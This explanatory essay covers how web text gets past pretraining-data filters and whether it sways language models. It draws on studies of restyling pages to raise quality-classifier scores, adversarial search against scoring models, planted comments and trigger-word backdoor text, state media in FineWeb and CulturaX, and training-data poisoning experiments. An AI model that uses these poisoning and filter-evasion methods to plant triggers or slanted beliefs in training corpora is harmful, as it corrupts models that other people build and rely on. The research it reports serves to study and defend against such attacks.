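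### Why filtering helps, and when it goes too far

A filter with these biases can still improve a model. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on ever smaller top-scoring portions of a web corpus, using filters trained on several sets of good examples. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, generally rose as the filter became stricter.

As the filters became stricter, the models usually got better at predicting the good examples up to a point, then got worse. The exception was a filter that used ARC-Easy's own questions as the good examples. With two of the other example sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. This suggests that filtering didn't work by finding text like the good examples, since that should have made the models better at predicting them.

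This follows from the formula for the score. A strict filter favours text that is rare on the web, so the text it keeps resembles only the part of the good set that is least like the web. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one example set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top tenth but became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the test questions.

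They then compared two filters that used the same set of good examples. One was the usual classifier, and the other selected web text to match the good set as a whole. Models trained on the matched text predicted the good examples better but did worse on the test.

Another experiment used one filter to build a set of good text large enough to train on directly. Training on that set gave 50.1% accuracy, while using it only as examples for a second round of filtering gave 53.8%. The paper concludes that the benefit comes mainly from removing bad text, and that the score reflects similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

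Most of this evidence comes from small models and a single test, but it suggests that developers could get much of the benefit by discarding the worst pages rather than selecting only the best. That would keep more of the accurate text that is written in an unfashionable style.

According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, Gao found in 2021 that aggressive filtering could make GPT-style models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's target was a poor proxy for what the models needed. Gururangan and colleagues note that Gao's result was about GPT-3's filter.

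By contrast, the strictest cut-off that Li and colleagues tested did best. The two results are compatible, because the best cut-off depends on the example set and on how much text the model needs. When Reflection tested different cut-offs, its smallest models did best with the top 15% of web text and its largest with the top 30%. The full training run was much bigger than any of these tests, so Reflection chose the top 45%.

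*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that choosing text for quality and diversity together worked better than choosing by three quality scores alone. It also found that FineWeb-Edu's advantage over unfiltered FineWeb fell from 1.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.5% with a seven-billion-parameter model of a different type. If developers start to select for diversity, 100 promoted articles rewritten to the same template could lose some of the advantage the template gave them.

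### Restyling true text

Because the scores reward form, a group can raise an article's score without changing any facts. Gururangan and colleagues' results suggest how much this could help under GPT-3's rule. If an accurate first-person article scored 0.5, removing the pronouns would add 0.05 and doubling the length would add 0.09. The new score of 0.64 would raise the article's chance of selection from 2.6% to 6.3%, although a reader might prefer the shorter version. This estimate is rough because the results come from comparing different articles, not from editing the same ones.

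In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) directly tested how editing affects quality scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project, each trained on ratings from a different language model.

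| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Rewrites that newly pass a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral ratings) | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron ratings) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored two or less. The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu's figure as about 7%. Both figures are large for a filter that originally kept only about 9% of FineWeb's text. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined.

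In one example, rewriting a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76. The rewrite has a heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user". Its score rounds to 3, so the review would have entered FineWeb-Edu. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to be included. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed. So rewriting raises scores most for pages that don't already resemble a textbook.

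Part of the problem comes from the language model that supplied the ratings. The researchers asked master's students to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1, a newer version of FineWeb-Edu's rater. The 100 pages were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

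This experiment is more relevant to genuine text than most work on manipulation, because it used ordinary pages and the rewriting was meant to preserve their content. However, the researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies. All three classifiers also use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers would be. The experiment did not include DCLM's classifier, although Graf and colleagues tested rewriting against a complete pipeline.

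The averages may also understate what a determined group could do. Each page got a single rewrite, and the program that wrote it was not given the scores. A group with access to the classifier could write ten versions of an article and publish the one that scored highest.

The same method would raise the score of an article with false claims, so a developer can't infer anything about a page's accuracy from an increase in its score.

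### Attacks on text-scoring models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied stronger attacks than restyling on three types of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages that match a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

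Some of their attacks make many small edits. In each of up to 512 steps, a program tries up to 256 changed versions of a text and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The edits can be crude, such as swapping letters or repeating words. They can also be substitutions that a language model rates as plausible in context, or ones chosen with full access to the scoring model's internals. Other attacks insert an unrelated sentence, or copy the search query into an irrelevant passage.

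Defences that worked against one attack often failed against another. For example, a model trained to resist word swaps could still be vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training against several attacks at once gave stronger protection and also improved the models' performance on their ordinary tasks. Tamber and colleagues warn that a model can look much more robust than it is if the test allows the attacker only a few attempts. This warning applies to the Wikipedia-style experiment, which allowed only one attempt.

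None of the models they attacked was a pretraining filter, so each result needs its own case for carrying over:

- **Small edits** should carry over fairly well to classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's, which put a simple scoring layer on an embedding model much like those that retrievers use. But letter swaps and odd word choices would spoil the article, and earlier rule-based filters might remove it.
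- **Inserted sentences** also seem likely to work, because the score depends on everything in the text the classifier receives. An accurate article could gain from a closing sentence about its value to students.
- **Copied queries** have no exact counterpart, because a pretraining filter has no query. The nearest equivalent is wording typical of the good examples, such as the "Question:" and "Answer:" labels that raise DCLM scores.

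A group promoting true text has less freedom than these attackers had. The attackers' program only had to raise a score, so it could replace "reduces" with "increases" if that helped. The group would have to check every edit and reject any that changed the facts, including many that an automatic search would find.

The search would take little computing time. Anyone can privately run the public DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a draft as often as they like. The largest search that Tamber and colleagues allowed would score about 131,000 versions of one text. At the speed Penedo and colleagues reported for FineWeb-Edu, one high-end graphics processor would score that many versions of a 500-token page in a few minutes. A fastText classifier as fast as the Turkish one would need about 15 seconds. Secret, randomised or retrained filters would make such a search less useful.

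Tamber and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserted text fooled language models that were rating passages for relevance to a query. This weakness matters less in pretraining, because the language model usually rates only a small sample of pages. Reflection's judge labelled fewer than one in 100,000 of the distinct pages in its pool, so an outsider's page would almost certainly be scored only by the small classifier, which inherits the language model's preferences. A developer who could afford to have a language model rate every page would be exposed to both those preferences and the weakness to inserted text.

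### Changing the examples

Influencing the good examples would have more effect than editing any one article, because the examples affect every page's score. Suppose patient-written accounts of an illness make up 0.1% of both the good examples and the web, so they score 0.5. If a group raised their share of the good examples to 1%, all such accounts would score 0.91, including inaccurate ones and those by people who had never heard of the group.

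That would take about 1,800 extra examples in a set of good examples the size of DCLM's, but DCLM's set is already fixed. LLaMA's choice of examples was more open to manipulation because anyone can add a reference to Wikipedia, although other editors can remove it. Where a language model rates the pages, outsiders can publish pages but can't decide how the model rates them.

A classifier's scores depend as much on the ordinary pages in its training data as on the good ones. Suppose many promoters learned that worked physics problems score well and published enough of them to raise their share of the web from 0.1% to 1%. The next classifier trained on a fresh sample of the web would score such pages at 0.5 instead of 0.91, because they would no longer stand out from ordinary pages. The promoters would lose their advantage, and teachers who had been writing physics problems all along would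 also score lower. This correction would not happen if the group of promoters were small or if developers kept reusing an old classifier.

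## How much coordinated text gets through

A group's votes, links and edits matter only if the text they promote passes the developer's filters. Researchers have studied how often this happens by planting text in archived pages and running the filters, and by searching finished corpora for government-produced text.

### Planted comments

Graf and colleagues, who call their method HalfLife, simulated an attacker who posts reader comments on other people's websites. The attacker has no access to the developer's systems and can't tell which pages a crawler will visit, but can post automatically and run any filter a developer has published.

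They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in archived copies with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction software and filters. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that continues | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
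|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages. All five stages let through 0.13%, calculated by multiplying the pass rates measured at each stage, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

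The filters would have rejected most of these pages even without the planted text. When the original comments stayed in place, 7.2% of pages passed, compared with 5.5% with planted comments, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the gap significant. About 12% of the pages with planted comments passed the rules and the language filters, not far below the 15% of all raw captures that passed the same kinds of checks when the Olmo developers built Dolma 3.

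The 0.13% is the chance of success on a page picked at random from the crawl, and most of those pages have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, the chance of success is 3.9%. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a possible target because earlier research found that number enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. At their rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to reach 250 documents, but would post only about 6,300 comments.

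On the other hand, the first stage may be an overestimate, because a page can display old comments without accepting new ones. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. That count includes more pages than their whole main sample, so the 23% is only a rough guide. If it applied here and the attacker never registered an account, the overall chance would fall to 0.03%. Websites can also block automated posts or delete them before a crawler arrives, which archived copies can't show. Graf and colleagues successfully posted test comments on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, but those copies used default settings and had no moderators.

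Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit because it assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments, which would take about 100 million comments for a monthly crawl of three billion pages.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether advertisers could get their text into pretraining data by buying advertising slots. They found no text advertisements among more than a million slots on archived pages, because advertising networks fill the slots only when a visitor's browser loads the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text did not become part of the page. The few slots with readable text contained nothing that an advertiser had written. They left out sponsored articles, which sit in the main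 text of a page and would probably survive extraction as other articles do.

### Rewriting comments with feedback

Since the filters are public, an attacker could try rewriting a comment until it passes. Graf and colleagues tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a goal, such as spreading a false medical claim or a damaging story about a public figure. The model wrote a comment, the researchers ran the page through the filters, and the model used the results to try to improve its next attempt. The share of comments that survived filtering did not rise significantly over successive rounds.

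This could mean that the filters resist manipulation, or that they were already letting fluent text through, leaving little for rewriting to improve. One successful comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality classifier gave its page a score about 300 times the cut-off for that topic, so the comment did not need better wording.

The second explanation fits the other results better. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of one. On a page with 700 other words, a 37-word comment makes up 5% of the text. A comment that small can't get a French page classified as English, and it can do little to help a page that is mostly menus pass the filters. Those pages stay out of the corpus however the comment is worded, and even a dull comment gets in if the rest of its page is good.

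Pages with planted comments did at most slightly worse than pages with ordinary ones. If the filters had been detecting planted text, those pages should also have done clearly worse.

We can therefore infer little about whole articles from this result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did raise scores by rewriting entire pages. A group that controls all the text on a page has much more to gain from feedback than someone who controls one comment. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need to repeat the feedback test on complete articles, starting with some that fail.

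### Rephrasing by a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what planted text would survive this, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and split them into passages of up to 225 words. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rephrasing |
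|---|---|---|
| A plain claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| A meaningless trigger word attached to a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

Rephrasing removed nearly everything that depended on exact characters but kept most of what depended on meaning. Even in the harmful exchanges, it preserved the substance of the answer 70% of the time, though it almost always removed the trigger word.

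This result probably also holds for genuine text. The instruction asked for a paraphrase and did not mention accuracy, so a true claim in plain prose should survive rephrasing about as often as the claims about companies did. If a developer trained only on rephrased pages, the 0.13% chance would fall to about 0.09%.

However, Graf and colleagues checked only whether the main claim was still there. An article about a neglected disease also contains doses, dates and statements of uncertainty, and a paraphrase could keep the claim that a drug helps but drop the warning that the trial was small. Nobody appears to have measured how often promoted true text loses such details.

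### From planted comments to existing pages

HalfLife covers one open pipeline and doesn't test promoting existing true articles. Such articles skip the comment stage, which removed 96.6% of pages.

An article is also usually the main text of its page, which extraction software tries to keep. Whether it passes the filters depends largely on its own wording and layout, whereas a comment's chances depend on whatever else is on the page. Both differences should help a well-written article. But Graf and colleagues did not change any page's votes or links, so their results can't show how much organised promotion would improve its chances.

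### State media in FineWeb

Audits of finished corpora show what text got in, even when the pipeline kept only part of its crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates them on funding, ownership and editorial control. They then matched the outlets to web addresses and extracted every page from those addresses.

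The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. About 79 million come from English FineWeb and 39 million from FineWeb-2, which covers other languages.

When Li and colleagues kept only the latest version of the page at each address, 58 million distinct articles remained. The English part shrank from 79 million to 21 million. Each English article had appeared almost four times on average because FineWeb keeps copies from separate crawls.

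These counts can't provide a survival rate like HalfLife's, because they leave out the state-media pages that the filters removed. But they are better evidence about ordinary articles, because they cover pages that governments actually published and FineWeb's filters kept. Li and colleagues did not judge whether the articles were true. The outlets range from the BBC to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and even tightly controlled outlets publish some accurate information, such as football results.

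### Blocked crawlers

Li and colleagues classified the outlets as editorially controlled or independent. In English FineWeb, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in the first crawl of 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. The pages' shares of the whole corpus suggest that this change does not reflect a large increase in propaganda. The last two columns below are products of the published shares.

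| Crawl | State media, share of English pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of English pages | Independent outlets, share of English pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' page counts more than doubled around 2016, while those of independent outlets held steady. By 2025, controlled outlets' share of all English pages had fallen to slightly above its 2013 level, and independent outlets' share had fallen to about a twentieth of its earlier level.

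The last jump in controlled outlets' share of state-media pages came in two main steps, from about 70% in late 2023 to about 81% in early 2024, and then from 85% to 93% in the first half of 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump mostly to independent publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They did not check each site's crawling rules, so other changes in the crawl may have contributed.

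The labels introduce some error too. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. The American agency that runs Voice of America moved from independent to controlled that year, and its pages make the United States appear as a large producer of controlled media. But with the 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so relabelling can't account for most of the change.

In 2013 FineWeb had about three independent state-media pages for every two controlled ones. By mid-2025 it had one independent page for every 16 controlled ones. Much of that shift happened because publishers withdrew their own text for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to be paid for it.

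Blocking also affects accurate text more directly than the comment experiments do, because the missing pages come largely from public broadcasters with independent newsrooms.

State media is still a very small part of English FineWeb, and private newspapers are missing from the comparison. Li and colleagues say a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, but they did not calculate it. A model also learns about governments from encyclopedias, forums and private news sites, so the 93% does not describe all the political text it trains on.

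### Small languages and one-sided topics

State media can make up much more of a corpus in languages with little other text online. The table shows some of the highest shares in FineWeb-2, with three larger languages for comparison. Some outlets had no rating, so the rest of the pages are not all from independent outlets.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
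|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur share is only about 30,000 pages, which would be 0.004% of the Russian part. Graf and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for an attacker to saturate a small language. A university that put 30,000 accurate Uyghur articles online could likewise change the Uyghur part of the corpus as much as all the state outlets do now, if the crawler found the articles and the filters kept them.

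A high share isn't necessarily harmful. In Norwegian Nynorsk, it comes entirely from outlets rated as independent, and a public broadcaster may supply some of a small language's best-edited text.

One side can also dominate a topic in a widely used language. English FineWeb contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state media, about 50 times the 160,000 from Ukrainian state media. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from a subset of these articles and grouped the statements into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of the topics contained statements only from Russian outlets. On most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements.

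The two sides often described the same event in incompatible ways. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Many other statements, such as the date of a vote or the number of sailors on a ship, could be accurate and still reflect one side's choice of what to mention. This resembles the earlier example of 100 true articles, except that these outlets also publish false or disputed claims.

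### State text on other people's websites

Matching web addresses finds only the pages that an outlet publishes itself. Waight and colleagues instead searched for the wording, which also finds copies on other sites. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl.

They assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that presents officially approved news and Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with 189 million CulturaX documents.

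The comparison breaks each document into every sequence of five consecutive words. Two documents match if the cosine similarity of their sequences is at least 0.2. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the measure is:

**similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)**

Two articles with 500 sequences each would reach the 0.2 cut-off by sharing 100 of them. A 200-sequence script would also reach it if a website copied the whole script into a page with 5,000 sequences, since 200 / √(200 × 5,000) = 0.2. The cut-off is low to allow for the menus and advertisements that surround copied text on a web page. Waight and colleagues report that people who read matched pairs generally suspected copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source.

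The method matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate can therefore understate how much coordinated text there is on the topics a government cares about most.

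Waight and colleagues note that the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That comparison identifies the matched documents by copied wording but the Wikipedia pages by web address. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia's wording, using collections of similar size, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, and the rest came from other sites where people and publishers had reused the wording. This could help explain why Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, about an eighth of the CulturaX figure. The studies used different corpora and lists of outlets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who blocked every official Chinese domain would evidently have left most of the matched text in CulturaX.

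Waight and colleagues also looked for this wording in closed models. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. In tests from January 2025, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. Some of the wording probably got through whatever filters those companies used, although the test can't show how many documents contained it.

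The scripts had many more chances to enter the corpus because third parties copied them. An accurate press release would benefit in the same way if hundreds of sites reprinted it. The benefit would be smaller where a developer removes near copies across the whole corpus, unless each site surrounded the release with enough new material. A patient group also has to persuade newspapers to print its text, while a state can order them to.

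### Presence without intent

None of these audits shows that a government was trying to reach language models. Some of the pages in WorldStateMedia date from 2013, years before anyone trained a chatbot on web text. Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues later trained a model further on such text, but those experiments address its effects, not its purpose.

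### The Pravda network

Commentators have accused the Pravda network of trying to influence chatbots, but no one seems to have published a count of its pages in any pretraining corpus.

The best-known estimate, from a research group called the American Sunlight Project, is that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard repeated this figure in 2025. Even if it is accurate, a crawler may have collected far fewer. Common Crawl's lowest limit in 2022 was 1,000 addresses per domain. If all of the network's roughly 150 sites were separate domains at that limit, one crawl could collect at most 150,000 of their pages, or about 4% of a year's output. Better-linked sites would have higher limits, and later crawls could add more pages.

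Filtering would reduce the number further. The network republishes existing material, so deduplication should remove some copies, though translations into different languages would count as different texts. HalfLife found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed filtering. At that rate, about 8,000 of 150,000 captured pages would remain. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many of the network's pages pass.

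Researchers could measure the network's presence fairly easily in open corpora such as FineWeb, which keeps the address of every page. Li and colleagues used these addresses to find state media. Their dataset probably misses most of the network, because State Media Monitor lists media companies and the network consists of sites that repost other outlets' work.

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, acted without such a count. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that they blocked web domains associated with Russian propaganda but still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and dropped the topics concerned with geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The material they found after blocking the domains suggests that such content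 spreads well beyond the listed sites, as it did in CulturaX, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network was the source. The topic filter must have removed accurate history along with the propaganda.

Researchers also dispute whether chatbots repeat the network's claims from training or from search. NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. both tested chatbots that could search the web, so search alone could explain their results. *SWARM* (2026) searched the web for 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, with neutral and slanted versions of each query. Of the 2,183 pages in the released dataset, 15% came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda.

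Li and colleagues gave four language models retrieved state-media articles and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. With these articles, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than their unaided answers did in eight of 16 test conditions, and more often in two. When the models were given Wikipedia articles instead, agreement improved in seven of eight conditions. The newest model tested was from 2024, and current models may respond to sources differently.

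Switching off search would be a first step towards separating the two explanations. A chatbot that repeated a claim only with search on would probably have found it on a page, while one that repeated it either way might have learned it in training. Even a model that completes a sentence from one of the network's sites may have learned it from the Russian news agency that first published it. The most useful test phrases would therefore be ones found only on the network's sites, such as translation errors.

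## Whether a changed mix changes the model

Text that reaches a corpus may still have little effect on the finished model's output. The broadest evidence of an effect comes from a *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues that combines six studies of media control and language models.

| Study | Question | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does an open corpus contain Chinese state-coordinated text? | Count of matching documents |
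| 2 | Have commercial models memorised such text? | Phrase completion |
| 3 | Does further training on it change an open model's answers? | Experiment |
| 4 | Do commercial models favour China's government more in Chinese than in English? | Comparison of answers |
| 5 | Does the same happen with real users' questions? | Comparison of answers |
| 6 | Do other countries with little press freedom show the same pattern? | Correlation across countries |

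Only study 3 changed a model's training data and measured the result, so only study 3 can establish cause and effect.

### Further training on scripted news

The experiment used Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining separately on up to 64,000 documents from each of three sources:

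- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding state-coordinated text

They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version trained on none of the extra documents, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each retrained version's answer about half the time.

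After 6,400 scripted articles, when the researchers first tested it, the model's answers won almost 80% of the comparisons in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, but the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

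Ordinary web pages had some effect, so part of the shift may come from training on any Chinese text. But the scripted and unscripted news articles covered similar topics, so how much they covered a subject can't explain why their effects differed. Something in how the scripts presented those topics had an additional effect.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change in tone could count as much as a reversed answer.

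The experiment also gave the added text advantages it wouldn't have in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2's earlier training had included little Chinese, so 6,400 articles were a substantial addition. The articles also came last in training, and models tend to retain recent examples better than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model, but they stress that they don't know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

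The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among other languages, it was largest in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese, but it also appeared in English. A campaign in one language may therefore influence answers in another, though less strongly.

### How much of this applies to true text

Waight and colleagues did not measure how much of the scripted news was accurate. A scripted article can correctly date a party congress and also make a disputed claim about Chinese democracy. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of selection, framing and any false statements. To isolate selection, researchers would have to check the articles, remove the false claims and repeat the training on the rest.

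A smaller study in the paper's supplement is closer to the case of genuine text, examining public health communication about 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. Waight and colleagues say the results strongly suggest that institutions other than state media can influence models. An official schedule is accurate for the country that issues it, but a model that repeats it to someone in another country may give the wrong advice.

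They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of one kind of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Iceland's health ministry could meet all three conditions. An English-language patient group writing about a well-known disease would probably meet only the second, and if its articles were too similar, deduplication might remove most of them.

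### Differences between languages and countries

Waight and colleagues could not change the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English, reasoning that a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. They translated the answers so that evaluators couldn't tell which language each was originally in.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so GPT-3.5's Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything.

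The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

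The gap also appeared with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. It may affect more than direct requests for opinions. In a sample of Chinese users' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and only 30% were for information or an opinion.

These results fit the idea that state media changed the models, but they can't prove it. Chinese writers may have other reasons to describe their government favourably, and developers may tune their models differently in different languages. A model might also adapt its answers to the likely preferences of Chinese-speaking users.

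The international comparison covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four commercial models, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

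The pattern also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language and, for three of the four models, when Chinese did. It appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China.

But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they put online. They may suppress criticism as well as publish praise, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

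All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. On the paper's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that they replicated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models available at publication. They did not do this for study 3, so the causal evidence still comes from small open models.

### Preferences between two companies

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch, which avoids the problem of adding all the new text at the end. They mixed web text from Dolma 3 with short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

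For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers praising the favoured company. They used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. The test compared the probability the model gave an answer praising the favoured company with the probability it gave the same answer with the company names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

The table shows by how many percentage points the added text moved this score, compared with a model of the same size trained without it. The poison rate is the added text's share of all training tokens.

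| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% rate | Before tuning, 0.1% rate | After tuning, 0.001% rate | After tuning, 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, 100 times as much added text moved the largest model's preference less than twice as far. After tuning, the two rates had almost the same effect. The remaining shifts were small compared with the variation among models without any added text, which scored from 51.3% to 56.5%.

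Instruction tuning reduced the effect more in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. If that trend continued, text like this might produce almost no preference in a much larger chatbot. But the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Graf and colleagues used only one tuning recipe. Tuning may also have kept the preference out of chat-style answers without removing it from the model.

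The format of the text also mattered. The table covers texts written as exchanges between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed all the user and assistant labels, leaving text more like ordinary prose, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points before tuning. After tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, which is no sign of a lasting preference. Most genuine articles look more like the unlabelled text.

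### Share or amount

A poison rate of 0.001% means more added text in a larger training run. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate how much added text each model was trained on and compare models with similar amounts.

| Added text | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 tokens | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
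| 284,000 tokens | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million tokens | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million tokens | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Models trained on similar amounts of the added text shifted by similar amounts, even when that text's share of their training data differed tenfold. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the text's smaller share. Model size and corpus size rose together in these runs, so the results can't separate their effects.

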